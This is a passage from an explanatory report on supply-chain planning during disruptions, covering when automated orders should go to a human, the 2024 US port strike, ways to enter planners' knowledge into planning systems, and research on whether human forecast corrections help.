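The students adjusted to the setting, but not enough. Kremer and colleagues found that this misjudgement reduces accuracy more in stable settings. Under the smoothing rule, using a weight of 0.39 where 0 is best raises the typical error by about 11%, while using 0.70 where 0.94 is best raises it by only about 3%. For a planner, reacting to noise in ordinary weeks may therefore do more damage than reacting a little too slowly in turbulent ones.

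Practice helped only modestly. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) had 240 students each play 20 rounds of the ball task in one setting, and revealed after each round when the switch had happened. The students earned 14.7% less than they would have with perfect reasoning. The bias was still there in the last four rounds, and most of the improvement came in settings where the signals were very clear. A planner who sees one port strike in ten years, and often never learns exactly when demand changed, has much less to learn from.

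The forecasting textbook chapter *Human judgment* concludes that forecasters overreact to short-term shocks and underreact to massive long-term shifts. The experiments support the somewhat narrower claim that people's reactions vary too little from one setting to another. Participants also saw only the draws or the sales figures. Detecting a change from such numbers alone is the task of the cumulative-sum alarm, and a company has good reason to leave it to the alarm. The experiments did not test whether a buyer understands what a strike ballot means for next month's delivery.

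### Which decisions should go to a person?

Once a company suspects that its model no longer fits, it has to decide which of the system's proposals still go through automatically. Sending them all to a planner isn't practical. A company that reorders each of 10,000 products every eight weeks handles 1,250 proposals a week. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 42 hours, compared with about five hours to check 21 false alarms at 15 minutes each.

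The size of the commitment is the easiest thing to limit. The importer could let its system place orders of up to 8,000 pumps, the usual quantity. The importer also needs a monthly limit on the total, or the system could place five such orders in a row.

The size of an order matters less if the company can undo it. If a factory accepts cancellations for a $2,000 fee during the first week, a $200,000 order puts only $2,000 at risk until the week is over. Chartering a plane is final once it takes off. Letting an offer expire can be final too, so a rule that always holds back uncertain orders has its own risks.

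Distance from past conditions is harder to measure. The software can calculate how many standard deviations each input lies from its average and check whether a cumulative sum has passed its limit. But if an input has never varied, such as whether the importer's port is open, its standard deviation is zero and the distance can't be calculated. The software should send any new value of such an input to the planner, however small the order.

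The last consideration is how long the decision can wait. Suppose a shipping line offers space through another port on Friday night and wants an answer within two hours. The decision is large, hard to reverse and unlike anything in the records, and the planner is asleep. The company has to decide beforehand what the system may do in such cases. For instance, it may let the system reserve space with a refundable deposit but require it to phone somebody before paying the rest.

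These rules can use only the information the software has. When a freight agent warns of a strike, the port is still open and the order is a normal size, so every check passes. The planner therefore also needs a way to suspend automatic orders through that port at any time.

### How much should software do alone?

Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, argue for letting software agents act within limits. They say an agent can find a disruption, compare the options and carry out a response in minutes, a process that used to take days when staff passed information between separate systems. They want companies to decide before a disruption who may make which decisions and when an agent must ask for approval. Metzger leads industry AI at SAP, which sells planning software, and the article relies on argument and reports no trial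 of such agents in a disruption.

TechRadar's *The first 24 hours* (2026) makes a similar argument about speed. It was written by Trevor Jordaan, a director at Blue Yonder, another seller of supply-chain software. He cites research in which only 20% of supply-chain leaders said they could respond to a geopolitical disruption within 24 hours, while 38% needed more than a week. These figures don't measure the quality of the response. Much of the delay he describes comes from departments reviewing a plan one after another. A company could shorten this delay by giving one planner the authority to decide, as Jordaan recommends.

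The case for human approval rests on what happens outside ordinary conditions. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* warns that models can degrade silently as conditions change, and that automated forecasting, replenishment and routing falter in unexpected disruptions, as they did in the pandemic. It expects software to take over stable, repetitive replenishment and planners to keep the exceptions. But approval protects the company only if the planner is free to refuse. The same statement cites experiments in which managers were more likely to blame people for rejecting an AI system's advice, even when the rejection was correct. A planner in that position has a reason to approve everything. (Whether planners' corrections improve the plan is a separate question.)

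The two camps disagree less than it seems, since Gieger and Metzger also concede that a badly governed system makes wrong decisions faster and on a larger scale. They add that if many companies use similar data and software, their agents may all turn to the same suppliers and carriers at once. No single company can see this danger from its own data.

They propose building trust by having people check every action an agent proposes at first, then giving the agent more freedom as its record grows. This is sensible for ordinary orders, but 500 correct orders through an open port are very little evidence of what the agent will do when the port closes. The importer could reasonably raise the agent's limit for ordinary orders and leave it at zero for orders placed during a closure.

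## What do people tell the system, and how does it enter the plan?

A freight agent tells an importer that dockworkers at the port of arrival may strike next month. The importer's planning system has no field for this warning, only for quantities, dates, costs and limits, so the planner first has to work out which of these the news changes, and by how much.

The table below sorts what people know in a disruption by what it changes in the plan, with invented examples for the importer.

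| What a person knows | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| An event has happened | The dockworkers walked out this morning | The port's capacity, now zero |
| How long it may last | The union's strike fund covers about six weeks | The date the port reopens, and so the lead time |
| Which routes and plants it touches | The strike closes the container terminal but not the ferry port | Which shipments will be late |
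| What a government, union or army intends | The labour minister says she won't intervene | The chances of a short or a long strike |
| What law or sanctions forbid | New sanctions cover the company that makes the pump's motor | Which purchases the plan may include |
| What a supplier has said privately | The factory manager can run a night shift for a month | The factory's capacity |

The planner can enter a walkout or a sanction as a fact, because the walkout has happened and the sanction is a rule. The length of a strike and the intentions of a minister can only be estimated, so they need a probability. What a supplier says privately also needs judgement. The factory manager knows more about the factory than anyone outside it, but he also wants to keep the order, so his promise of a night shift deserves less trust than his admission that a machine has broken.

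In ordinary months, most context is about marketing. *Information use in supply chain forecasting* (Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal, 2015) cites a survey in which forecasters adjusted mainly for promotions, advertising and price changes. Limits on supply also mattered, and about 20% listed holidays and the weather. A company may therefore have a monthly meeting for news from the sales department but no routine for news from a freight agent.

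### The US port strike of October 2024

On 1 October 2024, dockworkers struck at about three dozen ports on the East and Gulf coasts of the United States, which handle about half of the country's seaborne imports. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), had last struck along the whole coast in 1977. It had since completed 13 contract negotiations peacefully, S&P Global (2024) reported, and importers had moved cargo to these ports from the West Coast, where disputes were common. Forty years of East Coast delivery records would have included no coast-wide strike.

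The warnings built up over eleven months. In November 2023 the union mentioned a possible strike in a press release about something else. *Opinions mixed on potential for disruption as ILA contract deadline inches closer* (Tirschwell, 2024) reported that sources on the employers' side disagreed in April 2024 about whether the threat was real. The union left the talks in June and did not return. Axios' *Philadelphia port workers could strike in October* (2024) reported that the analyst Moses Kopmar still considered a strike unlikely in mid-August.

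By late September there was much less doubt that a strike would happen. S&P Global reported that the shipping manager of a large agricultural exporter put the chance at 90%, and on 30 September the shipping association BIMCO, in *US Port Strikes* (2024), described a strike as almost certain. But by then it was too late for an importer with a four-week lead time to order extra goods by sea, because they had to order by 3 September for the goods to arrive before the walkout.

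People knew less about how long the strike would last. Fortune (2024) reported that Bank of America's analysts expected it to last a few days or weeks. They thought President Biden would then use the Taft-Hartley Act, a federal law that lets a president have strikers sent back to work for 80 days, although he had just said he wouldn't. On Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, 19 forecasters together gave a 19% chance that the strike would end by 6 October and a 56% chance that it would last until at least 14 October (*When will all work stoppages (either strikes or lockouts) involving the International*, 2024).

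The strike ended on 3 October, after three days. The ILA's *Joint Statement Regarding Master Contract* (2024) announced a tentative agreement on wages and extended the old contract until 15 January 2025. The employers had raised the six-year pay increase they were offering from nearly 50% to 62%. The outcome doesn't prove the forecasters wrong, since events with a 19% chance should happen about one time in five.

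The government's part in the settlement shows how carefully a planner has to read a statement of intent. *Biden Won't Block Potential Strike at U.S. Ports, Administration Says* (Baertlein and Shepardson, 2024) quoted an official on 17 September as saying that the administration was not considering Taft-Hartley. That was accurate, but it did not mean the government would stay out. According to S&P Global, Biden's officials mediated the terms that ended the strike because the union would not meet the employers face to face. The same article mentioned a precedent from 2023, when Biden sent his acting labour secretary to help settle the West Coast dispute. "No court order, but mediation is likely" would have been a better entry in the plan than "no intervention", and it points to a shorter strike.

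Knowing which cargo the strike affected mattered as much. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Port Strike’s Effect on Maritime Commerce* (2024), dockworkers stopped handling containers and car carriers, while oil tankers and ships with grain or coal in bulk could still load and unload. The strike also stopped car shipments through Brunswick, Charleston and New York, the fallback ports carmakers had switched to after a bridge collapse closed the port of Baltimore to cars in March 2024.

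The delay also outlasted the strike, by different amounts in different places. In August, Sea-Intelligence's *Impact of potential ILA strike* (2024) had estimated that ports would need four to six days to clear the backlog from each day of strike, or 12 to 18 days for this three-day strike. Afterwards, the Journal of Commerce (2024) reported that the Port of Virginia expected to be back to normal within 24 hours, while the trade journal AJOT cited estimates of two to three weeks or more for the coast's backlog. Ships were also behind schedule. Sea-Intelligence (2024) calculated that capacity from Asia to the East Coast would be 17% lower in mid-November if ships had lost three days, and almost 40% lower if they had lost a week, which it thought more realistic. An importer might therefore have struggled to find space on a ship six weeks after the strike, even if its port was back to normal.

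### Ways into the plan

The quickest way to use such knowledge is to override the system's result. The importer's planner can change the proposed order from 8,000 pumps to 14,000 in a minute, without any data on past strikes. But this changes only one order, and the system will use a four-week lead time again in the next cycle. Sroginis (2021) notes in *The use of contextual information in demand forecasting* that forecasters typically make such adjustments outside the forecasting software, which makes them hard to track and evaluate.

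The planner also has to choose the right figure to override. Raising the demand forecast to 2,500 pumps a week would produce about the right order for ten weeks' stock (4 × 2,500 = 10,000), but the finance department would expect a boom in sales, and the cumulative-sum alarm would go off after a week.

If an event recurs, the planner can add a variable for it to the forecasting model, like the flag that marked Black Friday in the 2021 retailing study. If two earlier floods raised sales by 300 and 500 pumps a week, the model will add about 400 to any future week that the planner marks as a flood. The same flag can serve hundreds of products. Sroginis calls such changes to the model judgmental model tuning. She found that demand planners at the company she studied could identify variables that mattered, but added variables inconsistently and too often.

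If the records contain only one flooded week, the model will treat anything else that happened that week, such as extra customers from a closed competitor, as an effect of the flood. If the records contain no floods, the planner also has to supply the size of the effect.

Some context is about the past, and the planner uses it to mark data as unrepresentative. Once the planner marks as missing the weeks when the importer had no pumps to sell, the strike no longer lowers the importer's 52-week average to 900. Suppliers to American retailers may have needed a similar correction in 2024. Bank of America's analysts thought that some retailers had brought shipments forward in case of a strike. Those retailers' suppliers might then have seen strong orders in summer and weak ones in autumn, although shoppers were buying as usual.

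A change to a lead time or a capacity corrects an assumption, so the system recalculates every figure that depends on it. With a lead time of 10 weeks, the importer's reorder point becomes 10 × 1,000 + 2 × 200 × √10, or about 11,300 pumps, and the system proposes a new order without further input.

For a closed port, capacity is a better field to change than lead time. Suppose the planner enters that the port can't unload anything for the next 10 weeks. The system can then work out that pumps ordered today will take 10 weeks, while pumps ordered two weeks from now will take only 8, because their ship will spend less time waiting. A fixed lead time of 10 weeks would be wrong for the second order.

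A constraint excludes some plans altogether. The planner adds it to the limits within which the optimisation routine already works:

pumps with motors from the sanctioned company = 0

A hard constraint suits legal prohibitions, because no saving makes a forbidden purchase acceptable. It is a poor way to enter an estimate, since setting arrivals to zero because of a 40% chance of a strike treats the strike as certain. Constraints can also conflict. If the model requires the importer to meet all demand and its only port is closed, no plan can satisfy both. One remedy is to let the model leave demand unmet at a set cost per pump.

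To preserve the 40%, the planner needs weighted scenarios. One scenario has the port open and the other has it closed, with weights of 60% and 40%. For each possible order, the system calculates:

average cost = 0.6 × cost if the port stays open + 0.4 × cost if it closes

It then proposes the order with the lowest average cost. This can be very different from the best order for the average lead time.

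### A 40% chance of a strike

Suppose the importer's planner thinks there is a 40% chance that the port closes and the lead time rises from 4 weeks to 10. The average lead time is then 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4 weeks. If the planner types 6.4 into the lead-time field, the system buys an extra 2.4 weeks' stock, or 2,400 pumps. But the company needs no extra pumps if the port stays open and 6,000 if it closes, so it ends up with either 2,400 too many or 3,600 too few.

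Suppose also that each missing pump costs $30 in lost profit and penalties, and each surplus pump costs $10 in storage and discounts. (These invented costs per pump are higher than in the strike-ballot example, which left out penalties and discounts.)

| Extra pumps | Cost if the port stays open | Cost if it closes | Average cost at a 40% chance | Average cost at a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
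| 0 | $0 | $180,000 | $72,000 | $9,000 |
| 2,400 | $24,000 | $108,000 | $57,600 | $28,200 |
| 6,000 | $60,000 | $0 | $36,000 | $57,000 |

At a 40% chance, covering all 6,000 earns the company an average of $36,000 more than buying nothing extra. If the true chance is 5%, the same order leaves the company $48,000 worse off on average.

The break-even point is the chance p at which the expected saving from one extra pump equals its expected waste:

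30 × p = 10 × (1 − p), so p = 25%

All 6,000 pumps have the same chance of being needed, so if the first is worth buying, the last is too. The company should buy all 6,000 if that chance is above 25% and none if it is below. Ordering 2,400, based on the average lead time, is never the best choice. The planner doesn't need a precise probability, because estimates of 30% and 90% lead to the same decision.

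The calculation assumes that customers want exactly 1,000 pumps a week, that the strike adds either six weeks or nothing, that the extra pumps arrive before the port closes, and that the company can't use another port. It leaves out the 800 pumps of safety stock, which would reduce the shortage to 5,200. It also gives every pump the same cost, although the last 1,000 surplus pumps may require a second warehouse, and a hospital may be among the customers who go without. Minimising the average cost makes sense only if the company can afford to lose $60,000 when no strike happens. Finally, the calculation assumes the planner decides once, whereas a real planner might wait a week for better information and risk missing the last ship.

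Real strikes can end on any day, so an intermediate quantity can be best. The company should still buy each pump that has more than a 25% chance of being needed. The example uses figures from Good Judgment Open's forecasts of the 2024 strike. The last column multiplies them by 40%, as if the strike itself had a 40% chance of happening.

| Date | Chance that the strike is still on, once it has begun | Same chance if the strike is only 40% likely to begin |
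|---|---|---|
| 7 October | 81% | 32% |
| 14 October | 56% | 22% |
| 28 October | 24% | 10% |
| 11 November | 14% | 6% |

Suppose a company had the importer's costs and its next ship was due on 1 October. If it had held these views in August and considered the strike certain, it should have bought almost four weeks of extra stock. If it had thought the strike 40% likely, it should have bought one to two weeks' worth. The strike lasted three days, so much of that stock would have been unnecessary, but that alone doesn't make buying it a mistake.

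### Typing the change in plain language

Planners often can't add a constraint or a scenario themselves. At Microsoft's cloud business, answering one what-if question used to take more than three operators and an on-call engineer, according to *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (2023). The company has since connected a language model to the software that plans which servers go to which data centre.

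*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a planner types a question, such as how the cost will change if a certain warehouse closes for a week. The software adds examples of earlier questions with the code that answers them, and sends everything to a language model. The language model writes a small change to the existing optimisation model, such as a new constraint. A conventional solver calculates the new plan, and the language model puts the result into words. The company's data don't have to go to the language model, which only writes the code that uses them.

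The answer to a what-if question is only for comparison with the current plan, but a planner can use the same method to change the plan. In one of Simchi-Levi and colleagues' examples, a winter storm shuts a factory for seven days. The planner asks for a plan that avoids the factory, and the system returns one with its cost, unmet demand and effect on profit. In another, a supplier's deliveries have slowed, and the planner reruns the system with the new lead time.

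Simchi-Levi and colleagues report an accuracy of around 90% with GPT-4, which much more capable models have since replaced. They estimate that the system cuts the time planners spend investigating the server plan by about 23%. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, and the figures are the company's own. The 2023 paper also reports an accuracy above 90%, but for questions similar to the examples given to the language model. Questions about a first port strike might well be less like those examples. Microsoft has limited the system to the most common what-if questions for now.

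Ordinary language is also less precise than an optimisation model. Simchi-Levi and colleagues give the example "Can we utilize factory F better?", which could mean lower costs, higher output or steadier output. If the importer's planner types "the port will be closed for six weeks", the language model should prompt the planner to specify whether ships will wait outside or unload somewhere else before it picks one.

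The system may write code that correctly solves a slightly different problem from the one described. This is more dangerous than code that crashes, because the planner will notice a crash but the resulting plan looks like any other. *VeriSimpl* (2026) calls these mistakes silent semantic errors. Its method uses a solver to generate simplified questions about the optimisation model. The questions are easy enough for a language model to reason about, and can reveal that the optimisation model doesn't match the description.

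These errors are common when a language model has to write a whole optimisation model. In *EvoOpt-LLM*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small language model to do this from written descriptions. It produced an optimisation model in 91% of cases, and 65.9% could run, but only 26.37% expressed the problem correctly. For the smaller task of adding a rule to a working model, they have the language model write new variables and constraints and leave the original objective and constraints unchanged. This works for a port closure but not for an offer of air freight at a higher price, because the price has to go into the objective.

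*PEARL* (2026) criticises systems that write a model in one pass, because they often invent constraints or produce models with no solution. Human modellers run a draft, look at what went wrong and revise it. *OptiRepair* (2026) automates part of this for supply-chain models that have no feasible plan. A language model finds the constraints that conflict and changes or removes some of them. The software then checks whether the repaired plan is sensible, such as whether orders swing too much from one period to the next.

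Such a repair could remove the constraint the planner has just added. If the importer's model has no feasible plan because the port is closed, deleting the closure makes the model solvable, but the new plan sends pumps to a closed port. The planner should therefore see each change as numbers, such as "arrivals: 0 in weeks 1 to 6", before the system acts on it, and check afterwards that the final plan is consistent with it.

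### Source, confidence and expiry date

Once the planner has entered a 40% chance of a strike, it is a number like any other in the system. A month later, a colleague may have no idea where it came from or whether it still holds. *AI without context is operational risk*, in Supply Chain Management Review, recommends storing the origin and confidence level of every such fact, as well as the reason for each override and what happened afterwards. A planner might have made these entries in 2024:

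| Entry | Source | Confidence | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president will not seek a court order | Administration official, quoted by Reuters on 17 September | 80% | At the next official statement, or on 1 October |
| A strike will begin on 1 October | Shipping manager of an exporter | 90% | 1 October |
| The ports will stay open | Joint statement by both sides on 3 October | 95% | 15 January 2025 |

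(The 80% and 95% are invented.)

A report's source shows whether it only repeats another report. S&P Global's September article also said that Biden did not intend to use Taft-Hartley, but it was citing Reuters. Suppose the planner begins with even odds and each source is right four times out of five. Two independent sources that agree raise the probability to 94%, while a report and its copy raise it only to 80%. The source also reveals motives. The ILA was negotiating when it declared that it would strike for as long as necessary.

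According to Fildes and colleagues, a forecaster given several statements should ideally drop the unreliable or irrelevant ones, estimate the effect of each of the others, and then combine the effects, allowing for any interactions. That is a lot to do in one's head. In an experiment by Sroginis, participants forecast better when the software had them break the information into parts, and they also made fewer and smaller adjustments.

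People have to state their confidence as a number because the decision depends on it. The importer should buy 6,000 extra pumps if the chance of a strike is above 25%, but "unlikely", as used in August 2024, could mean 10% or 35%.

An expiry date is necessary because estimates can change within hours. Before the strike, its probability on the betting market Polymarket, where the sums at stake were fairly small, fell from 95% to 76% while a writer for gCaptain was working on an article about it. During the strike, MNI's *Implied Probability Of Near-Term Port Strike End Falls Sharply* reported that the market's probability of the strike ending by 11 October had fallen from 75–80% to 41% in a day. The strike ended that same week, so the older figure was closer to the truth, though an importer could not have known that at the time.

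When deliveries return to normal, the system also won't correct a lead time that someone entered and forgot to change, though it would correct its own estimate. A lead time left at 10 weeks keeps the importer's reorder point about 6,500 pumps too high.

When an entry expires, the system should ask the planner what to do, since the old value may not be right either. The joint statement of October 2024 made a second strike possible on 15 January 2025, so a planner had to look again before then. On 8 January the two sides reached a deal that averted the strike, the employers' association announced (USMX, 2025). They kept the old contract in force while the union's members voted. The new contract runs until 30 September 2030, according to the ILA's *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen’s Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025). Last time, the first mention of a strike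 came almost eleven months before the contract expired, so a planner might set the next reminder for November 2029.

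## Do human corrections make plans better?

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that uses facts such as a professor's age and field to predict whether he will go to the cinema tonight. The formula gives a 90% chance, but someone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should overrule it, because it doesn't account for broken legs. A planner who hears about a dock strike has the same reason to overrule a 4-week lead-time estimate that doesn't account for the strike.

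The usual reply is that people who are free to overrule a formula tend to find too many exceptions, and their wrong corrections outnumber the right ones. Meehl himself made this argument in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), a review he wrote with Robyn Dawes and David Faust.

Both arguments can hold for the same planner. Suppose something outside the data upsets 20 of a company's 1,000 forecasts. The planner notices 18 of these cases, but she also sees a problem in 10% of the 980 ordinary forecasts, which makes 98 false alarms. Only 18 of her 116 warnings, or 16%, are right. At the costs in the importer's strike example, buying 6,000 extra pumps pays only if the chance of a strike is above 25%, so the company would lose money by acting on all her warnings. If she raised a false alarm in only 5% of ordinary cases, 27% of her warnings would be right, and acting on them would be barely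 profitable.

Researchers can measure how often planners' exceptions are real by comparing the system's forecast and the planner's version with what customers bought.

### Sixty thousand forecasts from four companies

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, studied more than 60,000 forecasts from three manufacturers of medicines, food and cleaning products and one national retailer. On average, planners' changes made forecasts more accurate in three of the four companies. Larger changes tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often reduced it. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which Fildes and colleagues see as a general bias towards optimism.

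An earlier working paper contains more detail. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, counted 66,068 forecasts for the next month at the manufacturers or the next week at the retailer. Planners changed between 61% and 92% of the forecasts at each manufacturer, but only 8% and 14% in the retailer's two product groups. The table shows how often they moved the forecast in the right direction, for changes below and above the median size. It also shows the error before and after the change, as a percentage of actual sales. (The averages leave out the most extreme 2% of values.)

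| Change | Right direction, smaller changes | Right direction, larger changes | Average error | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 55% | 74% | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 63% | 79% | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 36% | 61% | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 77% | 82% | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% |

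Small upward changes at the manufacturers improved the forecast only about half the time. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, suggest that planners make large changes only when they have good information, because doing so takes some courage. Planners seemed to make some of the small changes mainly to show that they had looked at the forecast.

A change in the right direction can still make a forecast worse if it is too large. If the system forecasts 1,000 pumps and customers buy 1,300, raising the forecast to 1,500 cuts the error from 300 to 200, but raising it to 1,700 increases the error to 400. A change helps only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the gap between the system's forecast and actual sales. Of the manufacturers' upward changes, 34% stopped short of actual sales, 32% overshot them and 34% went in the wrong direction.

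Of the manufacturers' upward changes that came right after a change in the wrong direction, 43% were also in the wrong direction. Such repeats should be rare if planners had only expected the effect of a promotion a month too early.

Part of the difference between upward and downward changes comes from measuring error as a percentage of actual sales. A forecast that is too low can't be wrong by more than 100%, but one that is too high can be wrong by several hundred per cent. A few bad upward changes therefore raise the average error a lot. The median is less sensitive to them, and at the manufacturers the median error fell for upward changes too. However, the high share of upward changes in the wrong direction doesn't depend on the measure.

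Across the three manufacturers, planners' changes cut the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin write that if planners had been allowed to make only downward changes, the gain would have been over 20 points. That figure matches the average gain on the downward changes alone. Averaged over all 7,405 forecasts these planners changed, the gain would be about 9 points, still two and a half times the actual gain. Fildes and Goodwin don't recommend banning upward changes at most companies, and an importer that sells pumps in a flood could hardly accept such a ban.

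The retailer's figures make its planners look worse than they deserve because, as Fildes and Goodwin learned, the planners often estimated a level that demand would rarely exceed so that the shops would not run out. The importer's planner could make the same mistake by raising the weekly forecast from 1,000 pumps to 1,200 to be safe. The system would then add its usual 800 pumps of safety stock to a four-week forecast that already contained an extra 800.

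The companies also could not learn much from their mistakes. In a survey of 149 forecasters, 69% said their company recorded the reasons for changes, but Fildes and Goodwin found that none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

### Corrections to better models

The four companies' systems mostly used variants of exponential smoothing, as the importer's system does to update its lead time. A more accurate model would leave planners less to correct, so their corrections might help less.

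In *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022) analysed 30 million forecasts from 2019 by an AI system at a large European retailer, each for one product in one store on one day. On average, planners' changes did not make the forecasts more accurate. Large increases were frequent and often inaccurate, while large decreases were rarer but generally more accurate. Price, freshness and discounts strongly influenced the planners' changes. A retailer has all of these in its own database, so a planner who adjusts for a discount may be adding an effect that the forecast already includes.

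*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reanalysed older data, applying one method to about 147,000 forecasts from six studies, and found similar results. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Large downward changes again did well. The paper found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. They seemed instead to respond to cues that were irrelevant or only weakly predictive of future sales, which supports the reply to Meehl's example.

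A more accurate forecast isn't always more profitable, and a retailer might gladly accept a worse one that avoids empty shelves. In their working paper *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) measured profit directly at a car-parts retailer. They report that merchants' overrides significantly reduced the profitability of the software's decisions overall. But merchants did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that the software has little sales history for a new part, while the merchant may know which cars are coming into the garages. Similarly, the importer's system has little data on port closures.

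*Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) combines two laboratory experiments with an analysis of about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was moving to an AI forecasting system. People corrected errors more strongly when they believed the forecast came from AI, even if its performance was identical to that of a traditional model. They made smaller changes as the algorithm improved. A company that has just installed an AI system should therefore expect some large corrections after the system's first visible mistakes, even if planners have no new information.

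In a field experiment in retail, Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, found that people improved machine-learning forecasts most when the forecasts were long-term and uncertainty was low. They were least likely to help with short-term forecasts under high uncertainty. This is a problem for the case for human corrections in a crisis, because a planner whose port has just closed needs a forecast only weeks ahead, under high uncertainty. However, uncertainty in retail sales usually comes from variation in customers' purchases, while much of the uncertainty after a port closes comes from one event that people can ask about.

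### Changing the model instead of its output

Judgmental model tuning, such as marking the weeks of a flood, should suit people better than changing the forecast because they only need to know when something happened. Sroginis tested this at a British household goods retailer.

Planners there used event markers such as "Back to college" freely. Of 197,007 sales series, 92% had at least one marked event, and one had 31 different events. Almost half of the marking was for products with at most three data points, too few for any model to estimate an effect.

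The retailer had not saved its system's original forecasts, so Sroginis built her own for comparison, using exponential smoothing with and without the planners' markers. For products and weeks in which planners had marked an event but made no other change, the markers made no difference to the forecast error. When she kept only the statistically significant markers for events and promotions, the error fell by about 10%. She chose these markers using all 111 weeks of data, including the 24 weeks on which she tested the forecasts, so the true gain is probably smaller. On average, only 11% of the event markers were significant, and about 5% of useless markers would pass the test by chance.

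Yet almost every type of event mattered for some product, so the main mistake was marking events for too many products. The importer would make the same mistake if it marked a flood for its whole catalogue when only pumps and hoses sold better.

Sroginis also compared forecasts that planners had changed directly with forecasts from her models. When planners lowered the forecast for one product in one store during a promotion, the scaled error was 13.4, compared with 18 to 20 for the models. But when they raised a product's forecast in all stores at once, the error was about 103, compared with 16 to 21 for the models. Some of that difference may come from the retailer's software, which she could not test separately. The planners did worst where they had marked an event and then also changed the resulting forecast, which suggests they sometimes counted the event twice.

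### Asking only for what the system lacks

These studies mix planners who know something with planners who only have a hunch. Sroginis separated the two in an experiment with promotions. One group of 47 people received a system forecast that ignored the coming promotion. They changed the forecast in 95% of cases and reduced the error by 31%, although they raised the forecast by only 32% on average when about 50% was right. Another 47 received a forecast that already accounted for the promotion as well as possible, and their instructions said so. They still changed it in 90% of cases and nearly doubled the error.

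Corrections increased the good forecast's error by 56% when the information was broken into parts, compared with 95% when it was not, but results varied so much between people that the difference was not statistically significant.

One explanation is that people treat the system's forecast as advice. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong found in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using weights that stay roughly constant from one forecast to the next. They should change those weights when they have private information, meaning knowledge that the model was not given.

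Suppose the importer's planner always enters a number halfway between the system's forecast and her own estimate. This habit makes her change the forecast too much in an ordinary week and too little in a flood. In an ordinary week, the system forecasts 1,000 pumps and she guesses 1,200, so she enters 1,100. If the system is right, she has added an error of 100. Then a flood hits, and she has good reason to expect orders for 2,000 pumps. The system still forecasts 1,000, so she enters 1,500, which is 500 too few.

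Balakrishnan and her co-authors had people forecast demand for 20 products and found that this habit raised the error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing people which inputs the algorithm used reduced the error by 25%. In a third, encouraging people to depart from the algorithm only because of private information reduced it by 34%. A planning system could help in the same way by displaying "port closures: not included" next to its lead time.

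The question people are asked also matters. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong compared asking people for a complete forecast with asking them how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information that only they have.

The second question is better because people are inconsistent. To give a complete forecast, the planner has to estimate ordinary demand in her head, although the system already does that more reliably. Suppose her estimate of ordinary demand is typically off by 150 pumps, her estimate of the flood's effect is off by 100, and the two errors are independent. If the company subtracts the system's forecast from hers to find the effect of the flood, the typical error is:

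√(150² + 100²) ≈ 180 pumps

If the company asks only about the flood, the typical error is 100. The advantage of asking this way shrinks if she is very unsure about the flood. If her error about the flood is 300, asking only about it reduces the typical error from about 335 to 300. Ibrahim and her co-authors proved in simplified models that the advantage depends on the two kinds of error in this way and disappears if the forecaster is perfectly consistent. Their experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

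A company may also want to know whether its planner has information that its system lacks. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, propose looking at cases that the algorithm cannot distinguish. The importer's system, for example, estimates 4 weeks for every delivery in calm conditions. If the deliveries that worried the planner arrive late more often than the others, her worry contains information that the system lacks. If they don't, the company loses nothing by ignoring her worry.

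In human-guided learning, a model learns how much weight to give human judgement and its own predictions. Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand planning for the digital supply chain*, found this more accurate than letting people adjust the final forecast. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found that a procedure for removing planners' usual bias improved the forecasts they had adjusted.

Adjusting a planner's corrections according to her track record has a drawback in a crisis. Suppose the record shows that only half of her usual increases prove necessary, so the software halves all of them. When she raises the lead time from 4 weeks to 10 after a walkout, the software enters 7. If she was right, the company runs short for three weeks. Her past corrections for promotions are a poor guide to how reliable she is about strikes. The company should let the software adjust her corrections for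 promotions, but not those for strikes until it has a record of her strike forecasts.

The direction of the bias also varies. Planners in the four companies expected too much of good news, but participants in a 2015 experiment by Fildes and colleagues consistently underestimated the effect of promotions. A company should therefore measure its own planners' bias before correcting for it.

### Forecasting politics

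Much of what people know about a war or strike is really a political forecast, such as whether a minister will intervene. A planner's success with sales promotions is weak evidence that they can make such forecasts well. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested people's ability to forecast politics over about twenty years.

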